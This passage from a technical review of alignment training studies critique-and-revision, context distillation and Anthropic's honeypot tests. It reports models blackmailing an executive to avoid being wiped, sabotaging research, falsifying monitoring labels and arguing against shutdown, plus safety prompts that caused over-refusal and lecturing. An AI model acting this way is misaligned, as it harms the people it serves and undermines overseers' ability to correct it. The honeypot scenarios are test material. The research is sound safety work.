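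Both kinds of rewriting improved the summaries of larger models and did little for smaller ones. This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, who found that critiques helped smaller models most. The difference may come from the task. Removing an exact set of words from a summary or adding a missing fact requires precision, and a small model may fail even with good feedback. Turning down a harmful request is easier. A small model might not recognise the harm when given only a general request to revise, but could still decline after writing that its draft encourages a crime.

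Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can recognise more flaws than it can describe. They compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. In the first, the choice depends on the model's own yes-or-no judgement about flaws. In the second, the model criticises both answers, a person rates how valid and severe the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious problem is chosen. If the first method leads to better choices, the model must have some information about quality that it left out of its critiques.

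Choosing answers by the model's direct ratings worked better than choosing them by its critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Some of the gap may not come from flaws that the model detects but leaves out of its critiques, because a model could learn to recognise a careless annotator's writing style and rate the answer lower without identifying what was wrong with it.

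The gap between the problems a model notices and those it can put into words may partly explain why direct revision does so well. A model that rewrites a draft directly can fix problems it would have trouble describing. A critique of some other problem can draw the model's attention away from them.

### Why mistakes in reasoning are harder to correct

The case against self-written critiques is strongest for reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review, with no outside information about whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

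| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The researchers tried three wordings of the review request on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three lowered accuracy. When they used the correct answers to stop the models from revising answers that were already right, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on mathematics and 89.7% on common sense. The common-sense test is multiple choice, so learning that an answer is wrong improves the next guess by itself. Still, the models could evidently fix some mistakes, and their main problem was telling right answers from wrong ones.

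Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them*, identified feedback as the bottleneck by showing that models could correct a mistake once given its location. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached the same conclusion, finding that models can use reliable feedback but usually struggle to produce it without outside help.

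The repair-and-damage formula from the discussion of rounds can be extended to show when a critique is worth having. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are already good. A direct revision fixes a bad draft with probability $r_0$ and spoils a good one with probability $h_0$. Suppose that a critique identifies the real fault in a bad draft with probability $d$, after which the revision succeeds with probability $a$. On a good draft, the critique invents a fault with probability $f$, after which the revision spoils the answer with probability $b$. If the critique does neither, assume that the revision turns out like a direct one. The gain from using critiques is then

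$$(1-p)\,d\,(a-r_0) \;-\; p\,f\,(b-h_0).$$

For a large model removing obvious harm, $r_0$ is already close to 1, so $a$ cannot be much higher and the critique can improve the revision only slightly. Invented faults also do limited damage, since a refusal that becomes a little too stern is still harmless, so $b$ is small. For a smaller model, $r_0$ is lower and an accurate critique can help more. In the summary experiment, where people supplied the critiques and $d$ was close to 1, the difference $a-r_0$ was about 0.19 for the main shortcoming.

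Reasoning tasks have nearly the opposite profile. Models often miss the real mistake, so $d$ is low, and an invented mistake can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so $b$ is high. Good first answers make this worse by raising $p$. The formula leaves out any benefit from a critique's reasoning when it fails to identify the fault, which would count in favour of critiques.

Harm is also easier to see than a reasoning error. Instructions for stealing are visible in the text of the answer, and many different rewrites would remove them. But a mistake in a proof may look like any other line, and correcting it may mean rewriting every step after it. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that models can properly judge whether an answer is inappropriate but may have trouble finding errors in their own reasoning.

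The effect of a critique also depends on what the model was told before it wrote the draft. A mathematics problem already contains everything the model needs, so a request to check the answer adds no information. The helpful-only model in the 2022 loop, by contrast, was not told to avoid harm until it received the critique and revision requests. Kamoi and colleagues object that such experiments overstate self-correction, because the researchers could have put that goal in the original prompt. This is a fair objection to calling the result self-correction, but it matters less to a developer who only needs good revisions for training data. It does suggest that some of the improvement attributed to the critique may come from the new instruction.

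Huang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the concepts task from *Self-Refine*, where revision had appeared to help so much. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to include every concept in its sentence. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-correction. With a prompt that explicitly required every concept, it covered 81.8% at first and 75.1% after self-correction.

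These results come from 2022 and 2023 models and are a poor guide to the limits of current ones. Results from the newer tests described earlier are mixed. In *RefineBench*, models barely improved when they had to find the mistakes in their answers themselves, while in *RealCritic* one reasoning model kept benefiting from repeated critique.

The comparison is also harder to make with reasoning models, which may criticise the draft in their hidden reasoning and then produce what looks like a direct revision. The same could happen in pipelines that combine the review and the rewrite, such as the one used by Kutasov and colleagues. A fair test would need to give the model the same amount of reasoning with and without the written critique.

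### Making the revision depend on the critique

The simplest way to get a model to use a critique in its revision is to request the critique as a list of required changes instead of a paragraph. For the wifi draft, the changes might be to remove the app recommendation, decline to help, and explain that using the network without permission invades the neighbour's privacy. Each change is specific enough for a judge to check in the revision.

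Even when a revision makes most of the required changes, the critique may not have caused them. In the 2023 summary experiment, rewrites made without feedback fixed the main shortcoming 31% of the time. To measure how much the critique contributes, researchers can rewrite a sample of drafts without it as a baseline and count how many of the same changes appear.

Selection can strengthen the connection. Scheurer and colleagues sampled five rewrites and asked a language model whether each one incorporated the feedback. With $P(\text{Yes})$ and $P(\text{No})$ as the probabilities that the model gave to the two replies, the score for a rewrite was

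$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

They averaged this score over five versions of the question and kept the highest-scoring rewrite. That raised the share of rewrites that fixed the main shortcoming from 49.6% to 57.4%. The method favors rewrites that follow the feedback, even when the feedback is wrong.

The strictest design hides the draft. *Align Anything* (2024), which takes its inspiration from Constitutional AI, first trains a separate model to write feedback $c$ on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The original model then writes a new answer $y^*$ from the prompt and the feedback alone:

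$$c = M_\phi(x, y), \qquad y^* = M_\theta(x, c).$$

Everything that the new answer takes from the old one has to pass through the feedback. In terms of information,

$$I(y; y^* \mid x) \le I(y; c \mid x),$$

so the new answer can't reflect more about the old one than the feedback does. This prevents the model from copying a harmful sentence that the critic overlooked, although it may write a similar one again. It also loses any good part of the draft that the feedback doesn't describe.

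All of these designs make the revision depend more on the critic, which is a drawback if its critiques are often wrong. In the 2022 loop, the revision request offers some protection against bad critiques because it repeats the goal. A developer who wants revisions to follow the critique closely should first measure the critic's accuracy, for example by having people check a few hundred critiques against the drafts.

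## Rewriting answers to show reasons, not only to remove harm

The revision requests of 2022 are mostly instructions to remove something from an answer, so they give the model little guidance once the harm is gone. *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, is the most detailed recent account of a laboratory rewriting answers for its own alignment data. Kutasov and colleagues often started from answers that already recommended the right action. They rewrote these answers to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible and to explain why the action was right.

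### Tests that offer a harmful shortcut

The tests build on Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of models acting as agents inside fictional companies. The study deliberately gave the models no ethical way to reach their goals, and they consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail. Models preferred ethical routes when there were any. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had chosen harm in this way.

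Kutasov and colleagues used three tests, which they call *honeypots* because each gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or accept being wiped. In the other two, the model has a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rates below are averages over the three tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

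The researchers blame a gap in the safety training, since nearly all the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar agentic scenario falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that the model had learned the good behaviour as part of the Claude character and showed less of it when playing another character.

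### Good behaviour with and without explanation

The researchers first tried training on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and the researchers sampled responses to them. A judge model then kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant had not misbehaved. Supervised fine-tuning on these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

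The researchers then tried principle-conditioned generation, putting different short passages about values in the system prompt and again keeping only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Six of the passages each covered a single theme, such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions, and a seventh combined several. The combined passage worked best, reducing the misalignment rate to about 3%. Increasing the training set from 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. They repeated some of these measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so size alone does not explain the better datasets' advantage.

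Two of the printed responses show how the data differed. In one, written without a passage, the model inspects boat propellers and competes with a rival AI. It refuses to sabotage the rival but mostly discusses the rival's safety record and its own goals. In the other, written with the combined passage, the model considers changing the performance data that will decide its future. It notes that this would falsify records, calls the comparison unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. It also describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", closely following the passage's wording. Because the passage is deleted from the training example, that instruction appears there as the assistant's own conviction.

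In a shorter account for general readers, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the fall to 3% to "rewriting the responses". According to the full account, they sampled new responses under a changed prompt instead of revising drafts. The result is evidence about what a good training answer contains, but not about whether revision is the best way to get one.

### Advising a user who faces the dilemma

A model trained on close copies of a test may learn to handle the test and little else. The researchers therefore built a second dataset, *difficult advice*, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant has no tools or rival and faces no threat to its own existence.

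Kutasov and colleagues made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario. They used Sonnet 4 because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.
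4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. Claude answered the prompt with a passage in the system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution and included a relevant part of it, on being safe.
6. A new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it.

Step 4 was mainly about realism. In their guidance, the researchers complain that the simulated users introduce themselves by name, give too much background and organise their messages too neatly. They also warn against system prompts that claim the model has abilities it can detect it lacks, because the model then devotes its answer to disputing the premise.

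A transcript the researchers chose at random shows the result. A security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of network capacity. The rule dates from an automated response that cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, because the choice depends on details it doesn't have and should involve the people who run the grid. It asks what caused the earlier outage and whether that has been fixed. It suggests automating small, reversible measures, keeping human approval for anything that could cut off customers, and looking for ways to speed up approval. The request is harmless, so a reviser told only to remove harm would have found almost nothing to change.

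The table puts the results for Sonnet 4 together.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, sampled with the best values passage | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | not given | 2% |
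| Difficult advice without the answer rewrite (step 6) | not given | 19% |

Leaving out the prompt rewrite made no clear difference, since 2% is within the error bars of the full result. Leaving out the answer rewrite removed nearly all the benefit. The answers from step 5 lowered the original 22% by only 3 points, and the final rewrite lowered it by about 18 more.

The size of that effect is surprising, because Claude wrote the step 5 answers with guidance in its system prompt, and the same technique had worked well on the honeypots. One possible explanation is that a honeypot transcript shows the model what to do in almost the same situation as the test. Advice to a power company can help only if the model learns something more general from it, and the unrevised answers may have contained too little that the model could generalize from.

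The ablation shows that step 6, the last step, matters, but not which part of it produces the gain. The step gives the model a second attempt, a fresh context and a section of the constitution chosen for the problem, all at once. Claude already had part of the constitution in its system prompt when it wrote the first answers, so the gain did not come simply from seeing the document. The researchers don't report a rewrite made without the constitution, which would show how much of the improvement came from the second attempt.

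### Less data and broader effects

The advice data performed as well as the best honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, though this ratio probably overstates the saving. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, while the printed advice conversation has little more than 1,000. If that conversation is typical, the advice dataset contains somewhat under 3,000 conversations and the honeypot dataset about 28,000, roughly ten times as many. Each advice conversation also took several model calls to produce. The saving is still large, particularly for data so unlike the test.

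Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot datasets. They say that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. Honeypot training is therefore risky as well as narrow, because it improves the score on a test that developers use to detect a wider problem.

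Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, where Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalisation, because it trained on the same kind of honeypots as Sonnet 4.5. The later models did not, but their training changed in many other ways besides the addition of the rewritten data.

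Models that do well on these tests can still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. The researchers found these failures by exploring a wide range of simulated deployments. The paper also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

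### Whether the reasons cause the improvement

The researchers' explanation is that reasons generalise better than actions. An example of an assistant declining to commit blackmail teaches a model about blackmail, but one that explains why people should be able to overrule an AI also applies to sabotage, fraud and situations nobody thought to include. The researchers state this idea with varying confidence, calling it their "overall impression" at the start of the work but writing in the discussion that a model "must learn why" a behaviour makes sense.

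The best evidence that showing reasons helps is that the assistant refused the bait in both the weaker and the stronger honeypot datasets, and only the surrounding text differed. But that text differed in more than its reasons. A response written with a values passage, or rewritten against a constitution, may also be longer, calmer, better organised and more careful about uncertainty, and any of these could have helped.

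Once answers have been rewritten, the effects of length and style are hard to separate. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested the side effects of training on answers rewritten in a short, direct style. The rewritten answers had a median length of 143 characters, compared with 1,076 for the originals. To find out whether length or style caused the side effects, the researchers added a third dataset of originals cut to the same length as the rewrites. This did not settle the question, because cutting an answer also removes its hedges, lists and clarifying questions. Adding reasons to an answer creates a similar problem, since it makes the answer longer and also changes its tone.

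Another explanation is which model wrote the training answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced blackmail in a Gemini model to its fine-tuning data. The researchers used the same 10,000 prompts each time but changed which model answered them. The trained model still blackmailed when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when they came from the original dataset, written by other companies' models. About 540 of the prompts led to role-play. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with the other models' answers stopped the blackmail, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that this tendency spreads even through answers unrelated to blackmail.

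Something similar may explain why filtering did so little for Sonnet 4. The judge removed every transcript in which the model took the bait, but the rest came from a model inclined to take it and may have carried traces of that inclination. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar failure in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on simulated tool use made the model more likely to leak information in the agentic misalignment tests, and filtering the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the leak rate.

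On this view, the values passage worked because it made Claude write as a more principled character, and the stated reasons were only one sign of that character. The experiments on Sonnet 4 fit this explanation and the researchers' own equally well. Another result suggests that the text of the answers isn't all that matters. During training, Kutasov and colleagues also placed a "ruthless" passage, which tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, in front of well-behaved responses. Misalignment fell further, even though the responses gave the same reasons and only the instruction they resisted had changed.

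### Experiments that take the reasons out

A direct test would keep the rewritten answers but remove their reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran small experiments of this kind on Qwen models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They began with a trivial behaviour, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 150 worked mathematics problems with the final answers in boxes. They then gave it questions about gifts, food, facts and other subjects. The versions of the training data differed only in the first sentence of each answer.

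| First sentence of each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None added | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |
| A promise to put full effort into every question | 44.5% |

The first comparison is weaker support for teaching reasons than it looks, because the added sentence states a rule without explaining it. The researchers describe it as a minimal stand-in. The last two rows are a bigger problem, because a sentence that never mentions boxes produced about 60% of the gain. The researchers can't explain why, but they suggest that the remark about a larger set may make any prompt look like an exercise with a formatted answer. Without those controls, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the content of the added sentence.

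Their second experiment is closer to rewriting. GPT-4.1 used a short statement of principles about animal suffering to answer everyday questions involving animals. It then rewrote each answer to make the ethical reasons more explicit, and in a third version it replaced those reasons with practical ones. For a question about a harmless spider, all three versions recommend moving it outdoors. The second version mentions that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the third mentions avoiding mess. On new questions, models trained on the first two versions showed more concern for animals than the model trained on the third.

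This experiment separates ethical reasons from the recommendation more cleanly than any of the Claude experiments. But a judge scored the trained models on how much concern for animals they expressed, and the stripped data lacked that kind of language. The result shows that models repeat the kind of reason they train on, but not that the reasons lead to better decisions in a new situation, which the honeypot tests measure.

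A third experiment trained a model to argue against being shut down. Rewrites with more explicit arguments for staying in operation again produced the strongest behaviour, this time in conversations of up to eight turns with a simulated user. The stripped versions kept many practical arguments, so the experiment compares stronger reasons with weaker ones. It also shows that the technique works for bad values as well as good ones, so if explained behaviour generalises further, the effects of a mistaken explanation in a constitution will too.

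De la Fuente and Conmy compared rewrites by different models while keeping the first answers fixed. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the model being trained (the student) the two traits more strongly than the student's own rewrites did, but they also lowered its score more on a test of graduate-level science questions. In a later check, Sonnet 5's rewrites did similar damage, while those of a larger Qwen model did about as little as the student's own. The difference seems to depend on how closely the rewriter's text resembles what the student would write. Kutasov and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having Claude models write the data for a Claude model.

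### Other laboratories and newer models

The Claude results come from one company's models, constitution and tests, and the researchers warn that others may not be able to reproduce them. Fine-tuning data may also matter for other companies' models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, although it does not extend this claim to other model families.

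The closest outside evidence is the SIGMA experiment described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen model only on single-turn chats, yet its misalignment rate on the agentic tests fell steeply, so the transfer from chat to agents is not unique to Claude. The rate fell to 3.8% with the full dataset, which was built with eight attempts per starting scenario, and to 9.8% with a smaller dataset built with one.

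Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained model with its thinking turned off. Its misalignment rate rose to 38.4%, compared with 84.0% for the original model without thinking. The improvement shrank from 75 points to 46, which suggests that much of it, but not all, depends on the model reasoning before it acts. This fits the idea that training on reasons improves the model's own reasoning. However, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on hidden reasoning as well as answers, so turning thinking off also meant it was no longer working in the format it had learned. They also found that detailed rules worked about as well as explained values, which is evidence against the stronger claim that the model needs explanations.

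SIGMA achieved its result without rewriting. For their own pipeline, Kutasov and colleagues expect that more recent models could draft and improve a prompt in one step, and potentially do the same with the answer. The 19% result came from Sonnet 4, whose first answers left much room for improvement. If a newer model can write the final answer on its first attempt when given the right section of the constitution, rewriting is unnecessary. SIGMA doesn't settle this, because it kept the best of 16 answers to each question, and that selection may have provided some of the improvement that Sonnet 4 got from rewriting. A developer can test this by repeating the ablation with a current model, which takes two versions of a few thousand answers and two short training runs.

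## Context distillation: training a prompt's effect into the model

*Context distillation* trains a model to respond without a particular text in its prompt as it would respond with it. If the model already writes good answers when the text is present, a developer may not need to revise them. The technique is a year older than the critique-and-revision loop, which is close to a special case of it.

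### A prompt of fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted a pretrained model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Large models with this prompt did better on a test about avoiding harm, even though the assistant in the conversations never has to refuse a harmful request.

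The prompt left only about 1,500 tokens free in the models' 8,192-token context window. It also used compute and memory every time a model wrote an answer.

Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it would not reproduce the prompt's effect, as a toy experiment with counting shows. Let the prompt $C$ be the list 1, 2, …, 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next, then 65. When models were instead fine-tuned on the list, even heavily, they became very confident at counting but never learned to start at 64. Similarly, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes a model more likely to produce those conversations, whereas the researchers wanted a model that behaves as if it had just read them and was about to start a fifteenth.

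Their loss targets that behaviour directly. With $p_0$ as the original model and $p_\theta$ as the model in training, it is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big) = \sum_X p_0(X \mid C)\,\log\frac{p_0(X \mid C)}{p_\theta(X)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The loss is zero when the new model assigns every text $X$ the same probability that the old model assigned it with $C$ in its context.

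Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so Askell and colleagues used samples. They took existing text, half from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange questions and answers, and placed the prompt before it. At each position, they stored the 50 next tokens that their 52-billion-parameter model rated most likely, along with their probabilities, and grouped all other tokens into one extra category. They then trained models of every size to predict these probabilities from the same text without the prompt. Unlike in the revision loop, the prompted model never writes an answer. The model being trained also learns to match a full distribution at each position, rather than the single token used in SFT.

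### Results of the first version

To measure toxicity, the researchers had models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Distillation reduced toxicity about as much as prompting did, and on toxic openings both worked better in larger models. The reduction may be overstated, because the researchers say they explicitly asked only the prompted and distilled models for a non-toxic continuation. The comparison between prompting and distillation is fairer, since both sets of models received that request.

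People who chatted with both models preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, a lead of about 20 Elo points. The researchers call this weak evidence that distillation lost something. The model with the full prompt also beat a model prompted with only one example conversation by a similar margin. By this measure, distilling all 14 conversations worked about as well as keeping one of them in the prompt.

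Distilled models did better in the researchers' alignment tests than models simply fine-tuned on the prompt, but the gap became much smaller when the researchers gave the trained models a short prompt of two conversations.

Anthropic used context-distilled models as the starting point for its first RLHF assistant in April 2022, but had dropped the step by December. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues write that they had not seen much benefit from it because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more. They give no measurements, and their pretrained models had also improved in the meantime. The prompt they had distilled was about general good manners, so their remark is weak evidence about distilling a constitution. It does show that a larger gain later in training can make a modest early gain negligible, and the same could happen to a gain from revisions.

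### Distilling away a scratchpad

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the idea into a general recipe. A developer supplies four things: a source of inputs $x$, a template $T_T$ that builds the teacher's prompt, a template $T_S$ that builds the student's shorter prompt, and a function $f$ that extracts the final answer from the teacher's output. The teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in what they read and write. Training maximises

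$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid T_T(x))}\big[\log p_\theta\big(f(y) \mid T_S(x)\big)\big].$$

The important addition is the extractor $f$, which lets the teacher write out intermediate work, called a *scratchpad*, that the student never sees. In the main demonstration, a small model learned from 500 examples to add numbers of up to eight digits step by step, and got 93% of eight-digit sums right. Its student trained only on the final answers. The student improved from 0% to about 95% accuracy without a scratchpad, and used one eighth as many tokens.

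Snell and colleagues also confirmed the lesson of the counting example on the practical task of turning English questions into database queries. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 28.2% accuracy. Distilling that prompt kept nearly all of the benefit, at 27.9%, while fine-tuning directly on the eight examples reached 18.9%.

The critique-and-revision loop has almost the same structure.

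| Part of the recipe | Addition | Revision loop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A sum | A red-team prompt |
| Extra text the teacher reads | Instructions or training to work step by step | Worked examples, a critique request and a revision request |
| Intermediate work that $f$ removes | The scratchpad | The draft and the critique |
| What the student learns to write | The total | The revision |

Viewed as context distillation, the 2022 loop uses the draft and critique as a scratchpad that the new model learns to skip. The loop is not an exact match for context distillation, because its teacher and student start as different models and its context changes with each randomly drawn principle.

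Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, approximating each distribution with 100 sampled tokens, because training on single sampled tokens wastes information and makes the updates noisy. The comparison suggests that a developer running the critique-and-revision loop could do the same with little extra work. Once a draft and a critique are fixed, the reviser's probability for every next token is available and could be stored with the revision as a training target, provided the reviser and the model being trained use the same vocabulary.

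Some intermediate work may be too hard for a distilled model to skip, which would limit what context distillation can do. When Snell and colleagues distilled the addition scratchpad into a larger, general-purpose model, mixing 10,000 sums with many other tasks, its accuracy on eight-digit sums rose only from 1% to 17%. A model needs little intermediate reasoning to decline to help with a wifi break-in, but it may need much more to avoid a fault that emerged only after a long critique. A student trained on revisions that fix such faults could learn the tone of the revisions without learning to avoid the faults.

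Kutasov and colleagues also used context distillation when they put values passages in the system prompt and then deleted them. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment is another example, since it trains on answers written with a safety specification in the prompt.

### Llama 2's safety prompt

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used context distillation to make its open chat models safer. The developers put a *preprompt*, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before a red-team prompt and sampled an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on that answer with the preprompt removed. They generated many preprompts by filling templates with adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise".

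Annotators had labelled the red-team prompts by type of risk, so the developers could also write preprompts for specific risks. The preprompt for criminal content instructs the model to deal with any immediate danger, refuse, suggest legal alternatives and invite a different question. A generic preprompt raised the scores from a safety reward model (Meta's name for a preference model trained on safety comparisons), and a specific one raised them further.

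Higher scores did not always mean better answers. In one printed pair of answers, a user asks for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. The specific preprompt calls for evidence against the misinformation, but the resulting answer contains none and recommends critical thinking instead. The answer written with the generic preprompt at least states that the landing was real.

The preprompts also made some good answers worse. One user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without a preprompt, the model says no and explains that the symbol comes from a nineteenth-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. With a preprompt, it lectures the user about stereotypes and doesn't explain the symbol. According to the developers, the model was overemphasising the preprompt and falling back on generic concerns. The method also led to more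 false refusals on ordinary requests for help, so they used it only on adversarial prompts.

Even there, they added a check. Let $y$ be the model's ordinary answer, $y_C$ its answer with the preprompt, and $R$ the safety reward model. They kept $y_C$ for training only if

$$R(x, y_C) > R(x, y).$$

This helped because a preprompt greatly improved answers with low scores but often made answers with high scores worse. Repeated revision shows the same repair-and-damage pattern, and the same check would work in a revision loop, with the draft as $y$ and the revision as $y_C$.

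A safety reward model may not penalise an answer for being useless, which is a weakness of the check. In another example from Meta's developers, a user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. A model trained with a lot of safety data warns against sexual activity with pans, and gets 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. A model trained without safety data correctly treats it as food but gets only 0.53 for safety. A rule based on safety alone would choose the warning, so it would be sensible to also require that the helpfulness score not fall too far.

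It is also unclear how much of the prompt's effect the finished models absorbed. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta still used a safety prompt in all its reported evaluations to improve performance further, and later released that prompt as the default.

### Training on the student's own answers

All of these methods train the student on text it did not write. When it later answers a user, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. The revision loop has the same problem, because training on polished refusals gives the model few examples of how to recover from a bad opening sentence.

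Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, work at Microsoft, have the student write the training text. Each step goes as follows:

1. The student $p_\theta$ answers an input $x$ without the context $C$.
2. The teacher reads the context, the input and the student's answer $y$, and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position in $y$.
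3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The teacher never writes an answer of its own. If the student starts to recommend an app for breaking into a wifi network, a teacher with safety instructions should give the next words of that recommendation a low probability, and the update makes them less likely.

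This correction can fail late in an answer. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's signal collapses once the student is well into an unsafe response, presumably because the teacher, like any language model, tends to continue the text it is given. The paper also reports that instructions in the teacher's prompt change the style of its answers. As a result, many of the updates affect style and dilute those that affect safety.

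### Forward and reverse KL

Ye and colleagues also switched from the *forward* KL divergence that Askell and colleagues used, which puts the teacher's distribution first, to the *reverse* KL of on-policy distillation, which puts the student's first. The choice matters when the student is too small or trains too briefly to match the teacher exactly. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences reach zero.

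Suppose that a prompted teacher responds to a harmful request in three ways, and that training could produce either of two imperfect students.

| Response | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and explains why | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| Offers a safe alternative | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| Gives harmful instructions | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| **Forward KL** | | **0.31** | **1.59** |
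| **Reverse KL** | | **0.78** | **0.63** |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, even though that student gives harmful instructions 30% of the time. This is because forward KL weights each response by how often the *teacher* gives it, so the harmful response has a weight of 0.01. The narrow student has a higher forward KL because it almost never gives a response that the teacher gives half the time. That response alone contributes $0.495 \log(0.495/0.01) = 1.93$.

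Reverse KL weights each response by how often the *student* gives it. The broad student's harmful answers now contribute $0.30 \log(0.30/0.01) = 1.02$, so the narrow student has the lower divergence. The narrow student is as safe as the teacher, but it has nearly lost the ability to offer an alternative. Forward KL is therefore *mode-covering* (it spreads probability over everything the teacher does), and reverse KL is *mode-seeking*.

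*PolicyAlign* (2026) distils a written safety policy in this way. It gives the usual argument for reverse KL in safety training, which is that the student must not put probability on bad answers but doesn't need to reproduce every good one.

Ordinary SFT on a teacher's answers is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on the student. The revision loop therefore also minimizes forward KL.

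### Medical and safety prompts

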